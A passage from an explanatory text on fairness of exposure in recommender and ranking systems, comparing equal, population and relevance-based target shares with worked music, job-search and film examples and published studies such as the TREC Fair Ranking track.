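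Averaging the shares before calculating the distance is important. The distance between the average share and the target is 0.002. If the service instead calculated a distance for each list and then averaged the distances, it would get 0.276, because a shortage in one list could not offset an excess in the other.

Sapiezynski and colleagues saw this effect on a dating service. They repeated the same search every 15 minutes for a week and collected 672 lists of 100 profiles, which varied because the service kept changing the results. Black users received too little attention in some lists and too much in others, but combinations of several lists were more often balanced. The more steeply attention fell from the top of a list to the bottom, the more lists were needed for balance.

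The TREC competition included both situations. In one task, a coordinator drew up a single work list for all the editors on a project, so each team submitted one list of 500 articles per query and the organisers scored that list. In the other, editors searched for themselves and could see different results, so each team submitted 100 lists of 20 articles and the organisers scored the average exposure.

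Averaging over lists is not appropriate when a single list decides the outcome. A recruiter filling one vacancy may see one shortlist, and a woman ranked too low on it gains nothing if another employer's shortlist ranks other women too high. *Fairness in Ranking* (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, 2021) gives an example from university admissions. Half of eight applicants are women, but only one woman is among the four with the highest scores. Replacing the lowest-scoring man in the top four with the next woman balances the group. But if the university interviews people in order and may fill its places before reaching the end, the two men at the top still have an advantage. The university then has to alternate men and women so that every portion of the list is as balanced as possible.

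Averaging over different kinds of search can also hide a problem. If a job site ranks women high in searches for nurses and low in searches for engineers, its overall figures may look balanced even though female engineers are hard to find. Calculating the metric separately for each occupation would reveal this.

### Deciding who the provider is

The calculations so far assume that each track clearly belongs to A or B, but a track's group depends on which of the people behind it counts as its provider. If A means women, a song that a woman performs and two men wrote counts towards A in a metric for performers and towards B in a metric for songwriters. If A instead means artists on independent labels, gender is irrelevant. The choice of provider and groups should depend on whose treatment the metric is meant to measure.

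The metric also needs a rule for collaborations. Suppose A means women, and the first track in the example is a duet between a woman and a man. If the metric counts only the first-named artist, and that is the man, A's share stays at 16.1 per cent. Splitting the track equally raises it to 27.1 per cent. Counting any track that features a woman raises it to 38.1 per cent, which is above the 30 per cent target. The general formula allows an equal split because a(i, g) can be any number from 0 to 1, but the prefix test doesn't because it needs whole numbers of tracks.

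Research on recommender systems gives little guidance on these questions. *Much Ado About Gender* (Pinney, Raj and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 598 papers on search and recommendation from 2017 to 2021. Of these, 73 used gender as a variable, and only five of those dealt mainly with the gender of providers such as musicians and authors. Most of the 73 recorded only two genders, even when they acknowledged that there are more.

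If the gender label has only two values, a non-binary artist is put in the wrong group or in none, and nobody can measure how much exposure non-binary artists receive. Adding a third category fixes this but requires a target for that category. The TREC organisers used four categories: male, female, a third gender and unknown. Their labels described the people in Wikipedia articles, not the providers, but the same difficulties arise with artists.

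### Missing labels

The treatment of unknown providers can decide the result. Suppose the service does not know which group made the first two tracks in the example. There are several ways to proceed:

- If "unknown" is a third group, A has 16.1 per cent of exposure and the unknown group has 35.9 per cent.
- If the metric ignores the two tracks but leaves the others in their original positions, A has 25.1 per cent of the remaining exposure.
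- If the metric deletes the two tracks and moves the others up, A has 24.4 per cent.

Depending on who made the two tracks, A's true share could range from 16.1 to 52.0 per cent. The list might fall far short of the 30 per cent target or far exceed it, so honest reporting requires publishing the range.

Treating "unknown" as a group also requires a target share for it, which cannot be taken from population figures. For the task with many lists, the TREC organisers used the proportion of unknowns among the relevant articles, then applied their usual target to the rest.

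Gaps in the data may also affect some groups more than others. The TREC organisers took their labels from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. Wikidata had gender data for 99.98 per cent of the people with biographies on Wikipedia, but it listed a country of citizenship for only 74 per cent of the people in Wikidata. The organisers could not tell whether the missing citizenship data was random or concentrated in certain parts of the world. If artists from poorer countries are more likely to lack a label, a metric that excludes unlabelled artists will leave out many of the people it is meant to protect.

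### Guessing labels with software

Services sometimes fill gaps in group labels by inferring gender or race from names or photographs. Errors in these guesses can reverse a result. In the ten-track example, if the software mistakenly assigns the artist at position 4 to group B, group A's measured share falls from 16.1 to 6.6 per cent.

Using probabilities instead of definite labels partly solves this problem. If the software gives a 70 per cent probability that the artist at position 4 belongs to A, that track can count as 0.7 of an A track, which gives A a share of 13.3 per cent. Sapiezynski and colleagues did this with names on the CV site instead of discarding the ambiguous ones. The method works only if the probabilities are accurate for every group.

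Wrong labels do more damage when a service uses them to reorder its lists. Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021), in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, tested a re-ranking method that LinkedIn had used in its search tool for recruiters, using labels with the kinds of errors that five real inference tools make. The tools that inferred race often classified members of minorities as white, and a tool that analysed faces often classified women as men. With these labels, many of the re-ranked lists were closer to the original unfair list than to the list the method produced with correct labels. The re-ranking also disadvantaged some groups that had not been disadvantaged before.

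This can happen because the re-ranker promotes people according to their labels. When labels are wrong, it may promote someone outside the disadvantaged group and fail to promote someone in it, while its records show that the target has been met. Ghosh and colleagues advise against using inferred labels in fair ranking unless they are extremely accurate. Asking artists to identify themselves is more reliable, but some will prefer not to answer.

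### Belonging to several groups at once

Meeting separate targets for gender and race does not guarantee fairness to people who belong to two disadvantaged groups. A service could meet targets of 40 per cent of exposure for women and 30 per cent for Black artists by giving white women 40 per cent, Black men 30 per cent, white men 30 per cent and Black women none. Ekstrand and colleagues trace this concern to the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who described how hard it was for Black women to prove discrimination when an employer promoted both Black men and white women.

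The usual solution is to treat each combination of traits as a separate group with its own target. This works for two or three traits, but the number of combinations grows quickly as more are added. The TREC organisers combined all their categories, including gender, region, occupation and the age and popularity of the article, which produced more than 11 million groups, most of which a list of 500 articles cannot represent.

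The organisers multiplied each system's fairness score by its nDCG, so its results had to be both fair and relevant to score well. The best system scored 0.36 on all the combinations together, but between 0.63 and 0.72 on each category separately. A low score on millions of groups may mean only that the target was unattainable, so it is more informative to test a few combinations where there is reason to suspect unfairness.

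### Estimating a metric from a labelled sample

Researchers can often find out an artist's group by reading biographies or asking, but doing this for a whole catalogue is expensive. Kırnap and colleagues showed how to estimate a metric by labelling only a sample. They select items at random, with a higher chance of selection for those near the top of lists because these matter most to exposure.

They then correct for the uneven sampling. If an item had a probability θ of being in the sample, it counts as 1/θ items. A track with a one in two chance of selection therefore counts as two tracks, and one with a one in ten chance counts as ten. For plain counts in a list of k tracks:

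estimated share of g = (1/k) × Σ 1/θ(i)

The sum covers only the sampled tracks by group g. Multiplying each term by the attention weight of the track's position gives an estimate of exposure.

Kırnap and colleagues tested the method on 800 simulated systems, each returning 100 items for each of 50 queries. They knew every label, so they could hide 90 per cent of them and compare the estimates with the true values. They measured the typical size of the error and a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) that equals 1 when the estimates rank the systems by fairness in the correct order.

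| Method, with 10% of labels | Typical error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sample with correction | about 0.03 | 0.80 to 0.84 |
| Deleting unlabelled items | 0.11 to 0.14 | 0.56 to 0.60 |

Deleting unlabelled items made the systems look less fair than they were. With only a few labelled items left in each list, the groups' shares vary widely by chance, and the metric counts this variation as unfairness. The corrected estimates were also more accurate on real book recommendations for 5,000 people.

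Sampling every item with equal probability worked about as well for plain counts. It worked less well for exposure, where the rank correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.71, because it used up labels on items few people would notice.

Kırnap and colleagues describe their estimates as unbiased, meaning correct on average over many samples. This is true of the estimated shares but not of every distance calculated from them. If a group's true share equals its target, the absolute difference should be zero, but a sample that puts the share too high or too low gives a positive one. These errors cannot cancel out, so a fair system tends to look slightly unfair. The effect shrinks as the sample grows.

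The method also assumes that there are only two groups and that the labels in the sample are correct. It reduces the work of identifying an artist's group, but it cannot help if that group cannot be identified at all.

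## Equal shares and population shares

The two simplest target distributions are equal shares, which give every group or every provider the same share of exposure, and population shares, which give each group a share of exposure equal to its share of some population, such as the artists in a catalogue. Neither depends on estimates of how well a provider's work suits the consumer, so errors in those estimates cannot distort the target.

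Suppose the music service from the ten-track example has 1,000 tracks by 100 artists. Group A has 30 of the artists and 200 of the tracks, and group B has the rest. Half the people in the country where the service operates belong to A. The ten-track list gives A 16.1 per cent of the exposure.

### The case for equal shares

The argument for equal shares assumes that no artist has a prior claim to exposure. An artist owns her song, but the service creates the top spot in a listener's recommendations and decides who gets it. On that assumption, equal division is a natural starting point, and anyone who wants a different division has to justify it.

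Ekstrand and colleagues list four grounds for distributing a good, taken from the economist Hervé Moulin: rights that exist independently of the system, compensation for disadvantage, reward for contribution, and fitness, which means giving the good to whoever will use it best. Equal shares are based on the first ground, as are equal votes, which citizens get regardless of how well they would use them.

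Equal shares also suit new providers, because a service has little data on a track nobody has heard and can get more only by playing it to someone. Artists can also check an equal share easily, since they need only the total exposure and the number of artists, not access to the service's model of relevance.

### Demographic parity and expected exposure disparity

Researchers call equal exposure across groups demographic parity. Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, consider systems that can answer the same query with a different order each time. An item's expected exposure is its average exposure over those orders, and a group's is the total for its items. To measure inequality, they square the exposures and add them up, which they call expected exposure disparity. For the shares p(g) of k groups, this is:

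disparity = Σ p(g)²

The result is lowest, at 1/k, when all the shares are equal. In the ten-track list, it is 0.161² + 0.839², or 0.730, and the minimum for two groups is 0.5. The difference of 0.230 equals the summed squared distance between the list's shares and a target of 50 per cent each. Anyone who minimises this disparity is therefore using equal shares as the target, even though the formula doesn't include one. Diaz and colleagues note that population proportions could replace the equal shares.

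A service could reach the minimum disparity between individual items by shuffling its whole catalogue for every request, but the recommendations would be almost useless. Diaz and colleagues therefore measure the trade-off between disparity and relevance. Using a dataset of 10,000 web searches, they trained a ranking model for both relevance and demographic parity. It scored 0.178 on their summary measure of the trade-off, compared with 0.112 and 0.108 for two models trained only for relevance. The "demographic" groups in this test were three bands of web pages, sorted by how well other pages linked to them. The experiment shows that a model can be trained to promote equal shares, but it does not show that these three bands should receive them.

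### Equal shares for every provider

Equal shares can also apply to individual providers. The hierarchical exposure alignment method of Li, Hong and colleagues starts from a uniform target, which gives each of L providers a share of 1/L. They describe this as equal opportunity. One of their datasets, from the beer review site RateBeer, covers 1,645 brewers. Under this target, each brewer would get about 0.06 per cent of exposure, whether it made one beer or a hundred.

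They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when every provider has the same exposure and close to 1 when one provider has nearly all of it. Applied on top of a standard recommender, their method reduced the index from 0.73 to 0.63 for beauty brands on Amazon and from 0.94 to 0.85 for brewers, so exposure was still far from equal.

The method also sets a target for groups, and in these experiments the two targets conflicted. Li, Hong and colleagues ranked providers by past exposure, divided them into the top 20, middle 60 and bottom 20 per cent, and set each group's target at a third of total exposure. The last column of the table assumes that every provider within a group gets the same exposure.

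| Group by past exposure | Share of providers | Target for the group | Exposure per provider, where 1 is an equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 20% | 33.3% | 1.67 |
| Middle | 60% | 33.3% | 0.56 |
| Bottom | 20% | 33.3% | 1.67 |

A provider in the middle group would get a third as much exposure as one in the top group, even though the top group already had the most. Li, Hong and colleagues allow for such conflicts by splitting the KL divergence from the uniform target into three parts: the gap between groups, the gaps within groups, and a mismatch term for the difference between the two targets. The mismatch term is:

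Σ p(c) × ln(t(c)/u(c))

Here p(c) is the exposure that group c receives, t(c) is its group target and u(c) is the sum of its members' equal shares. If the system met the group target and divided exposure evenly within each group, the first two parts would be zero and the mismatch would be 0.145. The training objective does not include the mismatch, so a system could satisfy the objective perfectly without giving providers equal shares.

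Groups and individuals are still worth looking at together. When Li, Hong and colleagues tested earlier methods on the beauty brands, most of the methods improved the balance between groups but made exposure within groups less equal. CPFair moved the most exposure away from the top group, but much of it went to a few brands in the other two groups.

### Splitting a group changes everyone's share

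Each group's equal share depends on how many groups there are. In the music example, A and B each have a target of 50 per cent. If the service divides B into domestic and foreign artists, each of the three groups has a target of 33.3 per cent. A's target falls by 16.7 points, and B's artists have a combined target of 66.7 per cent. A's shortfall drops from 33.9 points to 17.2, although no artist, track or listener has changed.

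The same thing can happen with gender. Under strict equality, a service that sets targets for women and men gives each half of all exposure. If it adds a category for non-binary artists, each category gets a third, so correcting an omission in the labels cuts women's target by a third. The bands in Li, Hong and colleagues' experiments are even easier to redraw. Splitting the bottom fifth of providers into two groups would create four groups with a target of a quarter each, giving the bottom fifth a combined target of half.

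Equal shares for individual providers avoid this problem. If each of the 100 artists has a target of 1 per cent, A's total is 30 per cent however the service divides B. But the service has to decide who counts as one artist. If a band registers under two names, there are 101 artists, and the band's target rises from 1 to 1.98 per cent while everyone else's falls slightly. Sellers who can open several accounts have a similar incentive to do so.

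Equal group shares are easier to defend when something outside the recommender system defines the groups and gives each its own status. Each American state has two senators, whatever its population, and a broadcaster in a country with two official languages might reasonably give them equal time. Nobody can gain by redefining such groups in the data. Equal shares for women and men are also close to their population shares, which may be why equality seems more natural for gender than for continents or genres.

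### The case for population shares

Using population shares as the target means treating a list of recommendations as a selection from a larger pool. If a person's group has no bearing on whether the service should choose their work, fair selection will, on average, reproduce the mix of groups in the pool. Any one list can differ by chance. But if group A has 30 per cent of the artists and much less than 30 per cent of exposure over millions of lists, something other than chance is responsible, and the service should be able to explain it.

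Population shares have practical advantages over equal group shares. A group with three artists does not receive as much exposure as a group with 3,000. Splitting a group also leaves the other groups' targets unchanged, because the new groups' shares add up to the old group's share. If the service divides B's 70 artists into 40 domestic and 30 foreign artists, their targets are 40 and 30 per cent, and A's stays at 30 per cent.

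The target also rewards contribution, the third of Moulin's grounds. Boratto, Fenu and Marras (2021), in *Interplay between Upsampling and Regularization for Provider Fairness in Recommender Systems*, call this equity, meaning that a group that supplies a tenth of the catalogue should receive a tenth of the exposure. They divide credit for joint work among the groups involved.

The weak point is the assumption that group membership has no bearing on selection. This assumption is plausible for a guitarist's gender but not for a news report's language, because most readers want news in a language they understand.

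### Which population?

In the music example, there are at least three possible reference populations, and each gives A a different target.

| Reference population | A's target | A's shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks in the catalogue | 20% | 3.9 points |
| Artists in the catalogue | 30% | 13.9 points |
| People in society | 50% | 33.9 points |

If each group's target is proportional to its number of tracks, every track counts equally, so artists with more tracks count for more. A's artists average fewer than seven tracks each, while B's average more than eleven. A track-based target makes sense if each track is a separate piece of work that deserves to be heard, but it rewards quantity, so an artist who uploads ten remixes of one song increases their group's target.

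If the target is set by each group's share of artists, each artist counts once. This fits the concern with income and careers better, because artists are the ones who need an income. The average A track would then have to receive about 1.7 times as much exposure as the average B track.

The third target sets each group's share of exposure to its share of the population. It can be appropriate for a public broadcaster, whose audience pays for the service and may expect to hear itself represented. But to meet the target, the average A track would need four times as much exposure as the average B track, and the average A artist 2.3 times as much as the average B artist. Anyone who defends this target has to explain why the 30 A artists already on the service should receive exposure on behalf of people who never became artists.

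Geography complicates all three, because "society" could mean the country where the service is based, the country where the listener lives, or the world. An artist could be in the majority in one of these and in the minority in another.

### Image results for "CEO"

Image searches for "CEO" raise the same question about the people depicted. Suppose women run 10 per cent of leading firms, make up 30 per cent of all chief executives and are half of the public. Four of the 20 images on the first page of results show women. Matching women's share of leading firms would take two images, matching their share of all chief executives would take six, and matching their share of the public would take ten.

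The heads of leading firms are the right population for a journalist who wants photographs of the people who run the biggest companies. For someone who wants to know who works as a CEO, all chief executives are a better population, because the head of a firm with 20 employees is also a CEO. The search engine would still have to choose a country.

The argument for using the public's shares as the target is that the images may affect the people who see them. A girl who searches for "CEO" may draw conclusions about whether the job is open to her, and a page that reproduces today's shares could discourage her. One objection is that a page with ten women would be misleading, and might suggest that companies had already solved a problem they have not. This objection works well for photographs of real executives but less well for stock photographs, which often show models in suits. The models don't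 run companies, so we can't decide how many of them should be women from the facts about who does.

A target could instead be based on the pool of images that the search engine can draw on. If 15 per cent of available pictures labelled "CEO" show women, the target would be three images of women out of 20. This would be useful for testing whether the ranking made the pool's imbalance worse, but photographers and picture agencies would in effect have set the target.

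### Films, books and songs by continent

In *Provider Fairness Across Continents in Collaborative Recommender Systems*, Gómez, Boratto and Salamó (2022) grouped films by the continent that produced them and compared two targets, each continent's share of the films in the dataset and its share of the ratings.

| Continent | Share of films | Share of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 69.4% | 76.6% |
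| Europe | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Asia | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| Oceania | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Africa | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| South America | 0.25% | 0.03% |

The choice of target matters most for the smallest groups. If each of the 6,040 people in the dataset receives 20 recommendations, there are 120,800 slots. South America would get about 302 of them under the first target and 36 under the second. With equal shares for the six continents, it would get more than 20,000, although it accounts for only a quarter of one per cent of the films. Asia has more than half of the world's people but would get less than 4 per cent of the slots under either of the researchers' two targets.

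Films from outside the United States averaged 3.61 out of 5, and American films averaged 3.56, so people did not seem to rate foreign films less often because they thought them worse. These averages are only weak evidence of equal appeal, because people choose what to watch, and those who watched foreign films may have been the most likely to enjoy them.

The standard algorithms came closer to the shares of ratings than to the shares of films, as expected, since they learn from ratings. Gómez and colleagues then re-ranked the results, starting with 150 candidates per person. They swapped films into and out of the top 20 until each continent had its target share of slots, choosing the swaps that reduced predicted relevance least. They then swapped positions within the 20 until each continent had its target share of exposure. The method came very close to either target with little loss of accuracy.

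They used continents instead of countries because the films came from more than 60 countries, most of which had tiny shares. A follow-up paper, *Bringing Equity to Coarse and Fine-Grained Provider Groups in Recommender Systems* (Gómez, Contreras and colleagues, 2024), examined the imbalances between countries that such broad groups can hide. In one dataset of songs, British songs received 78 per cent of the ratings of European songs, and songs from 24 other countries received the rest. A service could therefore meet a target for Europe with British songs alone.

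One standard algorithm recommended songs from only two of the 54 countries in the data. Re-ranking by continent increased this to three, and a new method with targets for both continents and countries increased it to 16. This comparison exaggerates the problem with using broad groups such as continents, because the re-ranking by continent missed its continental targets by a wide margin. Another algorithm covered 48 countries before re-ranking and 49 after re-ranking by continent.

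### Which consumers see each group's work

A provider group can receive its full share of recommendations even if they go mainly to users who rarely choose its items. In *Enhancing recommender systems with provider fairness through preference distribution awareness*, Gómez, Contreras and colleagues (2025) used a dataset of online courses in which South American courses received 4.2 per cent of all ratings. Most of these came from learners in South America, whose ratings of the courses made up 3.6 per cent of all ratings. A service that recommended these courses mainly to North Americans could meet the overall target without helping the teachers or the learners much.

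The 2025 method therefore sets a target for each pairing of a consumer's continent with a provider's continent. For example, European readers' ratings of North American books made up 5.1 per cent of all ratings in the book dataset, so the target for recommending North American books to Europeans is 5.1 per cent of all recommendations. The method sorts candidates by pair and fills places from the least represented pairs first. For one algorithm, it reduced the sum of the absolute gaps between actual and target shares from 12.5 to 6.3 per cent.

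Gómez and colleagues' figures for books suggest that the remaining gap comes mainly from a mismatch between each continent's share of ratings and its share of recommendations, although they attribute it to a lack of suitable candidates. European readers supplied 7.1 per cent of the ratings but received about 10 per cent of the recommendations from every algorithm, before and after re-ranking. Every reader gets ten recommendations, so a continent's share of recommendations depends on how many readers it has, while its share of ratings also depends on how many books each reader rated. Re-ranking can change which books Europeans see but not how many recommendations they get. Almost all of the remaining 6.3 per cent comes from this mismatch. Setting a separate target for the readers of each continent would remove the mismatch.

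### When the catalogue already reflects exclusion

The book dataset used in the 2022 study contained no books from Africa or Asia. The target share for each continent was therefore zero, and a system that never recommended an African book would have met the target for Africa. The main objection to using a catalogue as the reference population is that it treats the catalogue's existing mix of providers as fair, even if some groups were kept out of it.

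Boratto and colleagues acknowledge that their target assumes whoever put the catalogue together did not leave groups out. They give the example of a platform that refuses courses taught by women, which would violate this assumption. They add that a group may be less common in a catalogue because certain kinds of items traditionally come from people of one gender. But that tradition can also result from exclusion. Ekstrand and colleagues distinguish errors in the data from societal bias, which is the difference between the world as it is and the world as it would be without illegitimate discrimination. A catalogue can therefore describe an industry accurately and still reflect societal bias.

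The best reply is that a catalogue target isolates what the recommender does. In the music example, A's share falls in three steps:

- from 50 per cent of society to 30 per cent of artists
- from 30 per cent of artists to 20 per cent of tracks
- from 20 per cent of tracks to 16.1 per cent of exposure

The recommender is directly responsible only for the last step, which accounts for 3.9 of the 33.9 points. The first two steps may have more to do with music lessons, record contracts and the cost of studio time. The service could publish all three steps to show how much the catalogue target leaves out, and it could also examine its own rules for admitting artists.

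This reply assumes that the steps are independent, but they may not be. Boratto and colleagues warn that providers who feel unfairly treated may lose trust in a platform and leave. If ten of A's 30 artists left because too few people heard them, A would have 20 of the remaining 90 artists, and its target would fall from 30 to 22.2 per cent. The target would then be easier to meet because the service had treated A badly. The service can avoid this by fixing the reference population at a set date, or by taking it from a source it does not control, such as a census of working musicians.

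### The TREC compromise

*Overview of the TREC 2021 Fair Ranking Track* (Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) explains how the organisers of the track, the research competition on search tools for Wikipedia editors, thought about setting a target for a collection they knew was skewed. Copying the existing mix of articles would have rewarded systems for reproducing Wikipedia's biases. Giving every group equal exposure would have ignored real differences in how many relevant articles each group had. Ideally, they would have used the mix that would exist if neither Wikipedia nor society were biased, but nobody has good data on that.

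They therefore averaged each group's share of the relevant articles with an outside share. For location, the outside share was the group's share of world population, and for gender it was an equal share. If women were the subjects of 15 per cent of the relevant biographies on a topic, their target would be the average of 15 and 50, or 32.5 per cent. For combinations of location and gender, the organisers multiplied the outside shares, so women from a region with 20 per cent of the world's population had an outside share of 10 per cent.

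The formula printed in the paper appears to add the number of relevant articles in each group to the group's share of the population. The accompanying text makes clear that the organisers averaged two distributions, so anyone applying the formula has to convert the article counts into shares first. Otherwise, for a topic with hundreds of relevant articles, the population shares would have almost no effect on the result.

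In 2021, teams knew that the organisers would measure fairness by location, but not that they would also measure it by gender. On the task with one list per query, fairness scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.83, where 1 is an exact match with the target. The 2022 competition kept the formula for location and gender, and Ekstrand and colleagues give the same reasons for it. The 2022 competition also replaced continents with smaller regions and added other categories. One was the first letter of the article's title, because editors often work through lists alphabetically, so articles late in the alphabet get less attention.

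World population is easier to defend as a target here than in a music service. The lists allocated editors' work, and one aim of the exercise was to improve coverage of neglected subjects. An article about an under-represented region gains from exposure because someone may improve it, and that exposure doesn't lead anyone to spend time on entertainment they don't want.

The argument for the compromise does not justify giving its two halves equal weight. If the outside share had a weight of one-quarter, the target for women in the example above would be 23.8 per cent instead of 32.5. The formula also uses shares of world population for topics specific to one place. If every relevant article on a topic concerned Europe, which has about a tenth of the world's people, Europe's target would be only about 55 per cent. A system could meet that target only by listing irrelevant articles about other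 continents.

### Recommending without a fixed catalogue

Recent work still tends to assume a fixed list of providers. Li, Hong and colleagues' 2026 method requires the number of providers, L, and the 2025 study by Gómez and colleagues requires a record of ratings for known items. A conventional recommender that uses a language model only to represent its items still has such a list, but a chatbot that names artists from what it learned in training has none, so there is no obvious pool of artists to compare its answers with.

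Equal shares for individual artists then become almost meaningless. If the pool is every artist with a recording, it could contain a million people. A researcher who collected 1,000 answers of ten names each would have 10,000 slots, so at least 99 per cent of the artists would not appear, however fair the chatbot was. Equal shares for groups remain possible, but they depend on how the researcher defines the groups.

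Population shares for groups require an outside list of artists. One option is the artists who appear in the model's training data. Comparing the model's answers with this list would show whether they were more skewed than the text it learned from, but the developer may not publish the data. The researcher would also have to decide whether an artist with 10,000 mentions counts the same as one with a single mention. Weighting artists by mentions would build fame into the target. Another option is a register of working musicians, which includes people the training data missed. It is closer to what artists care about, but registers cover some countries much better than others.

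The answers can also include artists who don't exist. A researcher can leave invented names out when calculating each group's share, but should report how many there were, because each took a place that a real artist could have had.

Many of these difficulties disappear if a shop or streaming service checks the chatbot's suggestions against its own stock, since the stock can then serve as the reference population. The researcher has to compare the final list with the whole stock, because the chatbot may never have suggested most of it. Comparing the list only with the suggestions that passed the check would hide this, just as a catalogue target hides the artists who never got into the catalogue.

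## Shares that follow relevance

Equal shares and population shares don't depend on whether anyone wants a provider's work. Many researchers prefer a target based on relevance, so that a track that suits many listeners gets more exposure than one that suits few. A weak version requires equal exposure for equally relevant items. A stronger version requires exposure proportional to relevance, so an item twice as relevant gets twice the exposure.

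### The case for relevance

On this view, providers earn exposure by offering what consumers want. Two of Moulin's four grounds support it: contribution, because the provider made something of value, and fitness, because exposure does most good when it goes to work its audience will like. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, compare this view to the principle of equity in economics and psychology, which makes people's rewards proportional to what they put in. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, add the free speech argument that being able to publish is worth little if a search engine keeps speakers from people who would want to listen.

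Consumers also give up less under such a target. If only a few of group A's tracks suit a listener, the service does not have to fill her list with others from the group that don't.

Sorting items by relevance can give them shares of exposure that are out of proportion to their relevance, because attention can fall much faster down a list than relevance does. Small differences in relevance then become large differences in exposure.

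### Six candidates for one job

Singh and Joachims illustrate this with a job site that ranks three men and three women for a software engineering post. A relevance of 0.77 means that 77 per cent of the employers who run the search would find the candidate suitable. The attention weights are 1/log₂(1 + i), as in the ten-track example.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
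| Candidate | Man | Man | Man | Woman | Woman | Woman |
| Relevance | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Attention weight | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

The men's average relevance is 0.81 and the women's is 0.78, a difference of 0.03. The men's average exposure is (1.00 + 0.63 + 0.50)/3, or 0.71, and the women's is (0.43 + 0.39 + 0.36)/3, or 0.39. The women are 4 per cent less relevant on average but get 45 per cent less exposure. (The paper prints slightly different relevance scores in two places, but these are the ones that reproduce its results.)

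To measure the disparity, Singh and Joachims divide each group's average exposure by its average relevance and compare the results:

ratio = (0.71/0.81) / (0.39/0.78) = 1.75

A ratio of 1 would mean that both groups get the same exposure for each unit of relevance. Here the men get 75 per cent more. The same rule can be written as a target distribution, in which each group's target is its share of the total relevance:

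T(g) = total relevance of group g / total relevance of all groups

The women's target is 2.34/4.77, or 49.1 per cent, and their measured share is 35.5 per cent.

Singh and Joachims point out that the men's small advantage in the example's relevance scores could come entirely from 3 per cent of employers being biased against women, but they do not try to correct the scores for that.

### Varying the order

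No single order of the six candidates meets the target, because the group with the first-placed candidate gets at least 52.7 per cent of exposure and neither group's target is above 50.9 per cent. A site can still meet the target on average by showing different orders to different employers, for example by putting the three men first in 53 per cent of searches and the three women first in the rest.

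Singh and Joachims look for the mixture that is most useful to employers. Let P(i, j) be the probability that candidate i appears in position j, u(i) the candidate's relevance and w(j) the position's attention weight. Their method chooses the probabilities that maximise:

Σ P(i, j) × u(i) × w(j)

The sum covers every candidate and position. The probabilities must add up to 1 for each candidate and for each position, and the exposure-to-relevance ratio must also be 1. This is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. A second step turns the probabilities into a set of ordinary rankings and a frequency for each. With six candidates, this takes at most 26 rankings, and in this example three are enough. The site can always give the same employer the same ranking, so that results don't change when someone repeats a search.

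In this example, giving both groups equal average exposure, without regard to relevance, lowers the ranking's total usefulness from 3.8193 to 3.8031, or by 0.4 per cent. The relevance-based target lowers it even less. The two targets differ more when the groups' relevance differs more. If the women's scores were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, equal exposure would still require the same mixture, so roughly every second candidate would be unsuitable.

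A relevance-based target can also be impossible to meet. With those low scores, the men would be about 40 times as relevant as the women, but even if the women took the bottom three of the six positions, the men would get only 1.82 times as much exposure. Singh and Joachims suggest adding other candidates to the list, which makes a wider range of exposure ratios possible.

As with distances, averaging over rankings has to come before comparing the groups. If two items from different groups alternate in first place, the ratio should be 1, but Schumacher and colleagues show that averaging the ratios of the two rankings gives 1.11.

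The group ratio also does not reflect how exposure is divided within each group. In Singh and Joachims's solution, exposure still drops steeply from the first man to the third, although their relevance is almost the same. They note that the method can treat each person as a group of one, which would extend proportionality to individuals.

### Amortised attention

Biega, Gummadi and Weikum start with individuals. They keep a running account for each provider and try to balance it over a series of rankings, which they call amortising attention. Let A(i) be the attention that provider i has received so far and R(i) the relevance that provider i has accumulated, with both scaled to add up to 1 in each ranking. Unfairness is then:

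unfairness = Σ |A(i) − R(i)|

Suppose two songs, X and Y, have 60 and 40 per cent of the relevance for a search, and only the song in first place gets any attention. Each time someone runs the search, the service gives first place to the song whose attention so far is furthest below the amount its relevance warrants.

| Ranking | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song in first place | X | Y | X | Y | X |
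| Attention so far (X, Y) | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 2 |
| Relevance so far (X, Y) | 0.6, 0.4 | 1.2, 0.8 | 1.8, 1.2 | 2.4, 1.6 | 3.0, 2.0 |
| Unfairness | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |

After five rankings, each song has received exactly the attention it was due. If the service had always put X first, unfairness would have reached 4.

The method also requires each ranking to keep a minimum fraction of the original order's quality. A list with Y first has 62 per cent of that quality under the formula Biega and colleagues use. If the minimum were 70 per cent, Y could never come first, and its share of attention would never match its share of relevance.

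They tested the method on Airbnb listings in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong, using guests' ratings as relevance and repeating one ranking 20,000 times. When only the top listing got attention, sorting by relevance increased unfairness by the same amount each time. Reordering with no minimum quality brought unfairness close to zero at regular intervals, each time every listing had had a turn at the top. Stricter minimums left more unfairness. Most listings had similar ratings near the top of the scale, which made rotation easy. On simulated data where relevance fell exponentially, the method could not change the order if the minimum quality was 50 per cent or higher.

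In a large catalogue, making exposure proportional to relevance can give most of the attention to tracks that a listener is unlikely to enjoy. Suppose ten tracks each have a 0.9 chance of suiting the listener and another 10,000 each have a 0.01 chance. The ten good tracks have a total relevance of 9 and the others have 100, so the others receive about 92 per cent of the exposure. Setting a minimum quality prevents this, but it overrides the target because exposure is then no longer proportional to relevance across the whole catalogue.

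The result also depends on how relevance is scaled. On a scale from 1 to 5, a film rated 4 gets twice the exposure of a film rated 2. If the scale ran from 0 to 4 instead, the ratings would be 3 and 1, and the first film would get three times as much exposure. Probabilities avoid this problem because zero has a definite meaning. Biega and colleagues rescale ratings linearly but say that a platform with better information could use another conversion.

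They also recognise that relevance is not always the right basis for exposure. If a platform suspects that its scores are biased and cannot correct them, or if it is listing election candidates, equal attention may be better. In their formula, this amounts to giving everyone the same relevance.

### Expected exposure

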